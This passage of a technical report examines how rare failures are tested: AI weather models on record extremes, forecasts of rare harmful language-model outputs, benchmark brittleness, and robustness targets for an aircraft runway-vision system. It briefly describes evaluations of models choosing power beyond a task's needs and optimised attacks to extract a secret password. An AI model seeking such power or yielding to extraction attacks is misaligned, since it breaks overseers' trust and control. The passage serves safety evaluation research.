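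The wind result is more robust, because HRES has the smallest errors against both ERA5 and the analysis. But it still depends on selecting records that occurred. When an AI model and HRES both forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against the analysis were mixed.

### Scores that count false alarms

A fairer comparison uses forecasts that give probabilities. Forecasters get these from an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts of the same period. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 40%. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble, here called IFS after its forecasting system, and newer AI models also produce ensembles.

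The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)² over all cases

Lower is better. In the example of the town, the honest forecast is a 40% chance of a record every day.

| Forecast | Score on the 40 record days | Score on the other 60 days | Score on all days |
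|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance every day | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Certain record every day | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| No record every day | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One random simulation, read as yes or no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A forecaster who predicts a record every day gets a perfect score if only the record days are scored. Scoring every day with the Brier score removes this incentive, because the score is then *proper*, meaning that forecasters can't expect to improve it by stating anything other than the probabilities they believe.

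The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes past the record. The *threshold-weighted* score adds that. It takes the squared error for every temperature z above the record t, and adds them all up:

threshold-weighted score = ∫ from t to ∞ of [P(forecast above z) − (1 if the outcome is above z, otherwise 0)]² dz

Suppose a second forecaster also gives a 40% chance of a record but thinks that the temperature can't go above 41°C. Both have a Brier score of 0.24. The threshold-weighted score averages 0.56 for the honest forecast and a worse 0.64 for the capped one, so it can detect the kind of cap that Zhang and colleagues suspected. It also includes days without a record, when any probability given to temperatures above 40°C worsens the score.

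Statisticians can apply the same score to single forecasts by first turning them into probabilities. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) based those probabilities on what happened after similar forecasts. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they tested. They fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they scored, so the result measures how much useful information the forecasts contain, but a forecaster could not count on the same accuracy in a new year. In a parallel test on 2022, they started every model from ECMWF's analysis and scored it against that analysis. They report that HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently better overall.

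### New results for heat, cold and wind

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared them with the IFS ensemble, both raw and with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output. Records were again relative to 1979–2017, and they treated ECMWF's analysis as the truth.

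| | IFS | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The second row gives the range across lead times. In about two-fifths of records, no member of the raw IFS ensemble was as hot as the actual weather. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every IFS member's forecast, even 36 and 12 hours ahead.

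The share of missed records can mislead because it counts only records that happened, so a model that tends to forecast temperatures that are too high will miss fewer. For example, the corrected IFS missed as few records as the AI models did, but it forecast too many records, while the AI models forecast roughly the right number. Its Brier score was also worse than theirs.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave a similar ranking with smaller differences. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS's Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the station records altogether, and the IFS missed 62–63%. Some of these misses are probably local peaks that no model on this grid would capture, because a station measures one spot while a grid cell averages over many square kilometres. The AI models' lead was much smaller when judged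 against ERA5, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts of cold and wind, using four AI ensembles and lead times of two to ten days. They measured how far each event went past the 1979–2021 record in units of local variability (the standard deviation of that month's extreme from year to year). The table shows the range of the four models' improvements over the IFS, measured by the threshold-weighted score with ERA5 as the truth.

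| | Heat | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| All records, two days ahead | 18–34% | 34–41% |
| All records, ten days ahead | 2–10% | 9–17% |
| Beyond the record by two units, two days ahead | 55–62% | 20–42% |
| Cases beyond the record by two units | 28 | 203 |

For heat, the AI models' lead grew as the margin above the old record increased, whereas a ceiling near that record would be expected to shrink it. But most of that gain came from days without such extremes. At a margin of two units, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS by 61% on the threshold-weighted score, but its forecasts for the 28 extremes that occurred were 18% worse on an ordinary score of the full forecast.

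The IFS had forecast heat this extreme about eight times as often as it happened. The false alarms hurt its score badly, but forecasting extreme heat so often helped it on the few real cases. Avoiding false alarms is useful, since people stop acting on warnings that keep proving wrong, but it is a different strength from predicting the heat that does arrive. The cold results are better evidence on real extremes. For the 203 deepest cold cases, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted error was about half that of the IFS.

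The AI models' results were less favourable for wind. In forecasts of record winds two days ahead, three of the models beat the IFS by 16–19%, while the fourth, the small GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two units above the record, two of those three were slightly worse than the IFS.

### What the October tests leave open

Both replies rely on data from a single year, 2022. The 28 extreme heat cases are grid cells at particular times, and several may belong to the same heatwave, so they provide even less evidence than 28 separate heatwaves would.

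The records are also local. London's 2022 heat was new for London, but global training data includes such temperatures from many hotter places. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet could apply some of what it learned about cyclones in one ocean to another, and Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. A model can therefore do well on local records and still fail on an event that has no counterpart anywhere in its training data. Strong tropical cyclones were such events for FourCastNet when it was trained without any. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such a limit, and they recommend more experiments that remove events from training.

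The models' training periods also differ. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data up to 2021, while GenCast-mini's training data stopped at 2018. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017. If they used the same version of WeatherNext 2, some of their records may have been no more extreme than local weather from 2018 to 2021 in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by defining records relative to the years up to 2021, but WeatherNext 2 was still trained on more recent weather than GenCast-mini.

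Tropical cyclones remain difficult even for AI ensembles. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the IFS for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, and the IFS came closer. The models may have learned this error from their training data, ERA5, which also understates cyclone winds. That would be a different problem from failing to extrapolate, and it would need a different remedy. These models had also trained on strong cyclones, so the test does not repeat the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

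Messori and colleagues still concluded in November 2026 that physics-based models have the advantage on record-breaking events. They excluded preprints from their formal review, so it did not cover the October replies. Engelke told Physics World that the team behind the original study is now testing AI ensembles the same way.

### Designing an out-of-distribution test

A test of extrapolation must use cases outside the range of all the data the model has learned from. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that a random split doesn't ensure this for a model that generates rainstorms. The study instead withheld all 96 storm periods beyond a set combination of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Removing events from training sets the boundary most clearly, provided that the team also trains a comparison model on an equally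 small dataset that keeps those events. Researchers used the same idea when they removed drawings from CLIP's training images.

Few teams can afford to retrain a large model several times. Teams that instead test a finished model on new extremes should set the threshold from old data and score every case, whether or not the extreme occurred. If a hospital reviewed only patients who developed sepsis, an alarm that flagged every patient would look perfect. Results on the real events are still worth reporting separately, because a model can get a good overall score mainly by avoiding false alarms, as WeatherNext 2 did for heat.

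The models being compared should produce the same kind of output, or the team should convert their outputs to one kind before scoring. It also helps to repeat the scoring with a second set of reference data, preferably one that none of the models trained on, such as observations from the weather stations. If the ranking changes, as it did for heat in 2020, it reflects the choice of reference data more than the quality of the models.

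## Language models: estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Weather breaks local records every year, so researchers can score forecasting models on real extremes. Developers of language models, however, often have to estimate how likely a failure is before it has ever happened. They may test a model on a few thousand *prompts* (the questions or instructions it receives) and then release it to answer billions.

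### A failure with a chance of one in ten million

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in ten million, at random, the chance of at least one such answer in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 0.0000001.

| Prompts answered | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost certain |

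A test on 10,000 prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce about a hundred such dangerous answers. If 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate, which still allows up to about 300,000 failures in a billion prompts.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

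In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by estimating the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A language model chooses each word or part of a word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. A prompt that has never caused a failure may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

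Most of the experiments calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, which takes a single run of the model. Counting harmful answers in any wording requires sampling many answers per prompt, which takes far more computation.

The more prompts a model receives, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. The method forecasts how fast that worst case grows:

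1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × s + b.
4. For n future prompts, find the score that one prompt in n should exceed: Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

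The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which gives a straight line far enough into the tail. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements at a few shallow depths.

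This invented example fits the line through two prompts instead of ten. Among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth riskiest has 0.01%. Their scores are −1.93 and −2.22, and the shares are 1/1,000 and 10/1,000, so a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.5 and Q is −1.36, which converts back to an elicitation probability of about 2%.

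| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 5.4% (forecast) |

If the team had sampled one answer per prompt, the test would probably have found no failures. The forecasts are not upper limits. On average, one prompt in n exceeds Q(n), so the chance that at least one of n prompts does is about 63%, as in the ten-million row of the first table.

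### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on harmful information that models should refuse to give. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

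| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Yet Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Longer tests improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

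The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In a second set of experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was an action their developers wouldn't want, such as gaining more power than a task needs. The researchers varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and forecast the highest probability of the unwanted choice. The method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Its lead was much smaller in the cases a developer most needs to forecast, where no test prompt had made the unwanted choice more likely than not. There the method's error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

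No experiment extrapolated by more than a few powers of ten. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion spans six powers of ten, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

A team could test more prompts if estimating each prompt's probability of causing a failure took less computation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies *importance sampling* to language models for this purpose. Researchers sample from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 10,000 times as likely, each one sampled counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's kinds of failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model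 and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Such methods estimate the risk of particular prompts, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out when these forecasts are too high or too low. They break the error for the worst prompt into four parts:

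forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missed-group term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few top scores. It is positive on average for almost any test size a team would choose, so forecasts are usually too high, which is safer than too low. The curvature term depends on whether the tail bends away from a straight line, and can raise or lower the forecast.

The missed-group term is the dangerous one, and it appears when a small group of very risky prompts is absent from the test set but present in use. In the invented example, suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a type on which the model fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, but a million prompts from users would include about ten. The forecast failure rate for the worst prompt is 5.4%, when the true rate is 90%.

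Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its failures are easier to forecast. At each training step they split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They fit the line to the small set, forecast the highest risks in the large one and calculate

forecastability loss = w₁(forecast₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(forecast₂ − actual₂)² + …

where each term covers one of the riskiest tasks and the weights, w, balance short and long extrapolations. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

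A model can also reduce it by failing more often in a regular way, which often happened in early attempts. Schwarzer and Niekum now block any adjustment that would raise a task's risk. They also penalize the loss of the model's original abilities.

They tried this on two small problems. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had a password in its instructions and had to keep it secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. In the second, a program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts had traps. A small test set would contain no layouts with traps about 86% of the time, while the large set would contain at least one about 95% of the time.

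The table shows how much each kind of training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast. "Corrected" means the researchers also used past errors to adjust the finished forecasts.

| | Ordinary training on the same tasks | Ordinary, corrected | Forecastability training | Forecastability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | under 20-fold | under 20-fold | about 60-fold | about 75-fold |
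| Grid | 15-fold | 26-fold | 14-fold | 52-fold |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller. On the grid, the new training did no better than ordinary training until the researchers corrected the forecasts.

Both kinds of training made password leaks extremely unlikely, but the new one changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation less than a hundredth as much. On the grid, it reduced the worst-case loss by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

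Developers usually treat a finished model as fixed and look for better ways to test it. If training can also make the tests more informative, developers can aim for predictable failures as well as a low failure rate. A company with a reliable forecast of about five harmful answers a month can decide whether to release the model and how many people it needs to review flagged answers. It can't plan in the same way if the true number might be anywhere from zero to 5,000. Because a model that always fails is also predictable, developers still need to limit the failure rate.

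The evidence for this is still thin. A trial with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model showed the same ordering, but the gains were smaller and there were only three training runs. The training pools also contained the same rare kinds of task as the final tests, so the model had already seen the type of attack, though not the specific passwords. The experiments therefore don't show that training can make a kind of failure forecastable if nobody thought to include it in the training pool.

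### When future prompts come from a different source

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts, and they acknowledge that real users' prompts may not fit this assumption. Attackers try a new approach when one fails, and people find new uses for a model as it improves.

For example, a new app might start sending the model a kind of prompt that nobody had used before. The forecast would not cover these prompts, just as passing every daytime test does not limit how often a camera model fails at night. If the team kept drawing test prompts from the old source, a bigger test set would eventually include rare kinds of prompts, but never this new kind.

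Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the prompts that users send. Wrong forecasts would then be corrected sooner, although the first prompts of a new kind would still arrive before the update.

### HARMONY: does the average represent the parts?

The kinds of question can also stay the same while their mix changes. A benchmark average is a poor guide to a new mix if it mostly reflects one large topic. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to detect this. They divide a benchmark into k parts, grouping questions on which the model makes similar predictions. If w is a part's share of the questions, a the model's accuracy on it and μ the overall average, then

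closeness: Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/d)²)

weight: pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here d is a typical spread of the parts' accuracies, with a minimum of two percentage points. HARMONY is 1 when the weight is spread evenly over the parts, and near 0 when a single part has almost all of it. Two invented benchmarks show how it behaves:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
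|---|---|---|
| Parts | One with 80% of the questions, four with 5% each | Two with 50% each |
| Accuracy | 90% on the large part, 60% on each small one | 100% on one, 60% on the other |
| Average | 84% | 80% |
| HARMONY | about 0 | 1 |

The low value for benchmark 1 is a useful warning, because four weak topics don't show in its average. But benchmark 2 gets a perfect score because its two parts are the same size and the model's accuracy on each is 20 points from the 80% average. A team should therefore check the accuracy of each part even when HARMONY is high.

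Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed very similar questions to reduce the over-represented parts. Scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The original PubMedQA average could easily mislead a developer choosing a model for medical questions.

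### Reworded and altered questions

Users also ask the same question in different words. Paraphrasing usually has little effect on a strong model's average score, while typing errors lower it more. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points on average, and the most harmful type of word-level change, such as typos or split words, lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered the newer GPT-5.4's score from 95% to 79% on one set of common-sense questions, but only from 97% to 93% on school maths. Each set had just 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

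Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. A doctor who rephrased a question could get a different diagnosis for the same patient. Randomness explains only part of such changes. On a truthfulness test in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the small model Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of repeated tries with the same wording, but in 17.2% of comparisons between different wordings.

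The newest test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 current models. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often it would succeed on four tries out of four.

| Model | One try at one question | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at each of four related questions, all right |
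|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The altered versions weren't harder than the originals, so the drop in the last column comes mainly from requiring more correct answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 failed on each question independently, it would get all four questions in a group right 70.1% of the time (0.915⁴), close to the actual 73.7%. Failing one version therefore did little to predict failure on the others. Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that earlier models got wrong, so the failure rates on everyday questions are probably lower.

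But different models often failed on the same version. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and made few mistakes on the other three. That suggests a shared failure mode, though nobody yet knows what makes that version hard.

Requiring a model to succeed on every wording lowers its score more when there are more wordings. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. One of them, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording but only 38.2% in every wording. A model that got each of 21 wordings right 95.5% of the time, independently, would get all 21 right only 38% of the time, so the result doesn't mean that a typical rewording lowers accuracy by 55 points. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues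 did not measure whether people would agree that the answers stayed the same.

Altered questions can also be harder for ordinary reasons, such as containing larger numbers. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, changed the names and numbers in 100 school maths problems. It reported lower scores for all 25 models it tested and took this as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Accounting for the larger numbers in the altered problems removed the effect in four of those eight.

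These results give teams forecasting rare failures a reason to test on real user messages, including their mistakes. Benchmark prompts written in clean prose differ from those messages, and the riskiest ones may not be the prompts that cause failures after release.

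## Aircraft vision systems: robustness targets set before training

Aircraft engineers set a maximum rate for dangerous failures, work out how reliable each part has to be to meet it, and only then build the parts. Developers of language models, by contrast, usually train a model first and then estimate how often it will fail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aircraft safety in the EU, has been adapting the aircraft engineers' method to machine learning.

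One of its test cases was a camera system that finds the runway during landing. EASA studied it in 2020 with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, and a second joint project covered a system that spots other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project.

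Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side, the team builds the system at the bottom, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirement opposite. EASA and Daedalean added steps for data and training in the middle, which turned the V into a W. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tried the W-shaped process on runway guidance to see whether it could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification process (Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*).

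The example that follows uses a simplified runway system with invented numbers.

### Hazards and failure modes

The process starts by assessing the harm each kind of failure could cause. If the system shows no guidance, the pilots can climb away and try again. Erratic guidance is almost as harmless, because the pilots would notice it. The dangerous case is steady, plausible guidance to the wrong place, so the system should show no guidance when its estimate is uncertain.

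Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts instead and follows each possible failure through to the aircraft. Each failure fills one row of a long table. Here is one row for the runway system, turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | The model marks the runway's edges in each camera image |
| Failure mode | It marks a parallel taxiway instead |
| Likely cause | Low sun on wet tarmac hides the painted markings, and few training images show this |
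| Effect on the guidance | Steady, plausible guidance to a line 200 metres left of the runway |
| Effect on the aircraft | Landing on the taxiway, possibly into another aircraft |
| How anyone would notice | The marked strip is too narrow for the runway, or the pilots see that it is a taxiway |
| Safeguard | Remove the guidance and warn the pilots, who climb away |
| New requirements | Low-sun images from airports with parallel taxiways, and a target for accuracy in low sun |

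The team now has a data requirement and the need for a robustness target, and it hasn't trained anything yet.

Some industries also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which rows to deal with first. This ranking can mislead, because a minor fault with scores of 2, 10 and 5 has the same product, 100, as a fatal one with scores of 10, 2 and 5.

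A bigger weakness is that the table lists each type of failure separately. In the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests, one robot policy usually succeeded under either of two changes alone but failed almost nine times in ten when they were combined. A table with one row per change would have made that policy look more robust than it was.

### The operating domain

Next the team writes down where the system should work. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests asking applicants what the domain's boundaries are and what the system should not be used for. A first draft for the runway system might cover daylight landings on paved, snow-free runways at 200 listed airports, in visibility of at least five kilometres.

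The aircraft needs a way to detect when it is outside those limits. The National Academies warn that a detector that relies on a learned vision model will also make errors, so it helps to choose limits that the aircraft can check without the camera. The clock and satellite position show whether it is daylight and which airport lies ahead, and the airport's weather report gives the visibility.

The team then divides the domain into scenarios, such as "low sun ahead, wet runway, parallel taxiway". It sets a separate accuracy requirement for each, because a mistake does more harm in some scenarios than in others.

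### From the aircraft's failure rate to the model's target

Suppose the whole aircraft is allowed at most one dangerous failure per million landings. If the designers give a tenth of that allowance to runway guidance and keep the rest for brakes, landing gear and other systems, runway guidance may cause at most one dangerous failure per 10 million landings. Real limits depend on how much harm a failure would do, as in the safety integrity levels.

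Three things must go wrong for that to happen. The model marks the wrong place, a monitor (a separate program that checks whether the marked strip has the right shape and width) misses the error, and the backup fails too. The backup here is the pilots, who look out of the window. If the three fail independently,

chance of a dangerous landing = P(model wrong) × P(monitor misses the error) × P(backup fails)

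Say the monitor misses 1% of errors and the pilots miss 0.1%. Then

P(model wrong) ≤ 0.0000001 / (0.01 × 0.001) = 0.01

The model is allowed to be wrong on one landing in a hundred. Nobody knows how to train a vision model that errs only once in 10 million landings, but 99% accuracy is a realistic target that a team can check. By the rule of three, about 300 landings without an error are enough to show an error rate below 1%, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 30 million.

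The target depends heavily on the job. In the FAA project, Daedalean explains, one goal was to assess the camera system as a backup for other navigation, which made it a low-risk first use. If the aircraft followed the camera only on the one landing in 10,000 when its main navigation had failed, the same budget would allow the model to be wrong 10% of the time, even with no help from the pilots:

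0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

### When the parts fail together

The calculation for the main system assumed independent failures, and low sun breaks that assumption. It dazzles the camera that feeds both the model and the monitor, and it dazzles the pilots as well. Suppose one landing in a thousand faces low sun over a wet runway, and that each part's average failure rate is exactly as before:

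| | Ordinary landings (99.9%) | Low-sun landings (0.1%) | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 0.95% | 50% | 1% |
| Monitor would miss an error | 0.95% | 50% | 1% |
| Pilots would miss it too | 0.09% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous landings per 10 million | 0.8 | 250,000 | 251 |

Every part still meets its average target, but dangerous landings are about 250 times as common as allowed. Nearly all of them happen when the sun is low.

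Tests of each part on its own wouldn't reveal this. If engineers insert artificial errors into randomly chosen landings, the monitor misses 1% of them. Of the model's own errors it misses 3.4%, because 5% of those happen in low sun, where it misses half. And the pilots miss 7.4% of the errors that get past the monitor. The multiplication does give the right answer if the team measures each part on the landings where the earlier parts failed:

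1% × 3.4% × 7.4% ≈ 251 in 10 million

A better backup greatly reduces the risk but isn't enough on its own. Suppose the aircraft checks the vision model's output against its satellite position and an airport map, and this check fails 0.1% of the time regardless of lighting. Dangerous landings then drop to 3.4 in 10 million, without counting the pilots. That is still more than three times the budget because the model and the monitor continue to fail together.

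The team can now calculate a robustness target for low sun. If the model is wrong on at most 10% of low-sun landings, and the monitor misses at most 10% of errors there, the total falls to almost exactly one in 10 million. So the low-sun target is 90% accuracy. Although this is lower than the overall 99%, it requires a much larger improvement, from 50%.

Alternatively, the team could exclude low sun from the operating domain. The date, the time and the runway's heading are enough to calculate where the sun will be, so the aircraft can switch the guidance off in advance. Pilots would lose the guidance on one landing in a thousand, which may well be less of a burden than collecting the images.

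### Data requirements

Each part of a conventional system has a written specification, but the National Academies describe the training examples as the specification for a learned part. The team therefore has to state how much data each scenario needs and which conditions should vary within it. For the runway system, these might be the height of the sun, the wetness of the surface, the runway's width, the aircraft's tilt and the dirt on the lens.

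To find out how much data is enough, the team collects a little, trains a trial model and plots a *learning curve*, which shows how the error falls as the data grows. These curves often follow a regular pattern. In this invented one, four times the data halves the error:

| Recorded approaches | Landings on which the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% (measured) |
| 4,000 | 4% (measured) |
| 16,000 | 2% (predicted) |
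| 64,000 | 1% (predicted) |

Reaching a 1% error rate would take 64,000 recorded approaches. The team could accept 2%, which would take 16,000, if it built a monitor that missed 0.5% of errors instead of 1%, because the rate of undetected errors would still be 0.01%. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of data, the errors that remain and the cost of dealing with them elsewhere in the design.

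Developers often use simulated images for rare or dangerous scenarios. These images introduce their own distribution shift because a simulated wet runway never looks quite like a real one.

### Training and verification

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it tends to favour accuracy in common scenarios over rare ones. A team can instead weight errors more heavily during training in the scenarios where they would do most harm. It should also find out why the remaining errors occur. If the learning curve is still improving, more data will help. If fog hides the runway, more images of fog won't help, and the team needs a better camera or a narrower domain.

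The model must also output accurate probabilities for its estimates. If it gives a 99% probability that the runway's edge lies within two metres of the marked position, that should be true 99% of the time. A monitor can withdraw the guidance based on these probabilities.

The National Academies want a separate team to verify the model, using data that the team specified and collected itself. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are sound. For runways, it would make sense to hold back all the data from some airports for testing, for the same reason that hospital models need testing at a new hospital.

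Verifiers measure the error rate in each scenario and test whether the model relies on shortcuts. They might replace the fields around a runway with a town and check that the model still marks the same edges.

The monitor is much harder to verify than the model. By the rule of three, about 30 low-sun landings without an error would show that the model meets its 10% target there. To show that the monitor misses at most 10% of low-sun errors, the team needs about 30 errors, all of them caught. If the model errs on one low-sun landing in ten, collecting those errors takes about 300 such landings. The monitor's everyday target is 1%, which requires about 300 errors, again all caught. If the model errs once in a hundred everyday landings, that takes about 30,000 landings. Each landing counts as one test, however many images the camera takes. Inserting artificial errors, as most teams would, saves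 time, but the monitor may catch those and miss the model's real ones.

### Monitoring in flight

In flight, the system needs one detector for conditions outside its domain and another for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Making either detector more sensitive reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Suppose one landing in a thousand falls outside the domain, and a detector catches 99% of those but also raises an alarm on 2% of ordinary landings. In 100,000 landings, it would raise 99 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, and pilots would soon stop trusting it.

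A car can slow down and look again when it can't identify an object, but a landing aircraft can't slow down much. The fallback is to remove the vision system's guidance early enough for the pilots to use another landing aid or climb away, so the timing of the alarm matters as much as its accuracy.

Monitoring continues after each flight. EASA suggests that authorities ask operators how they will detect and respond to falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

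### What EASA asks for

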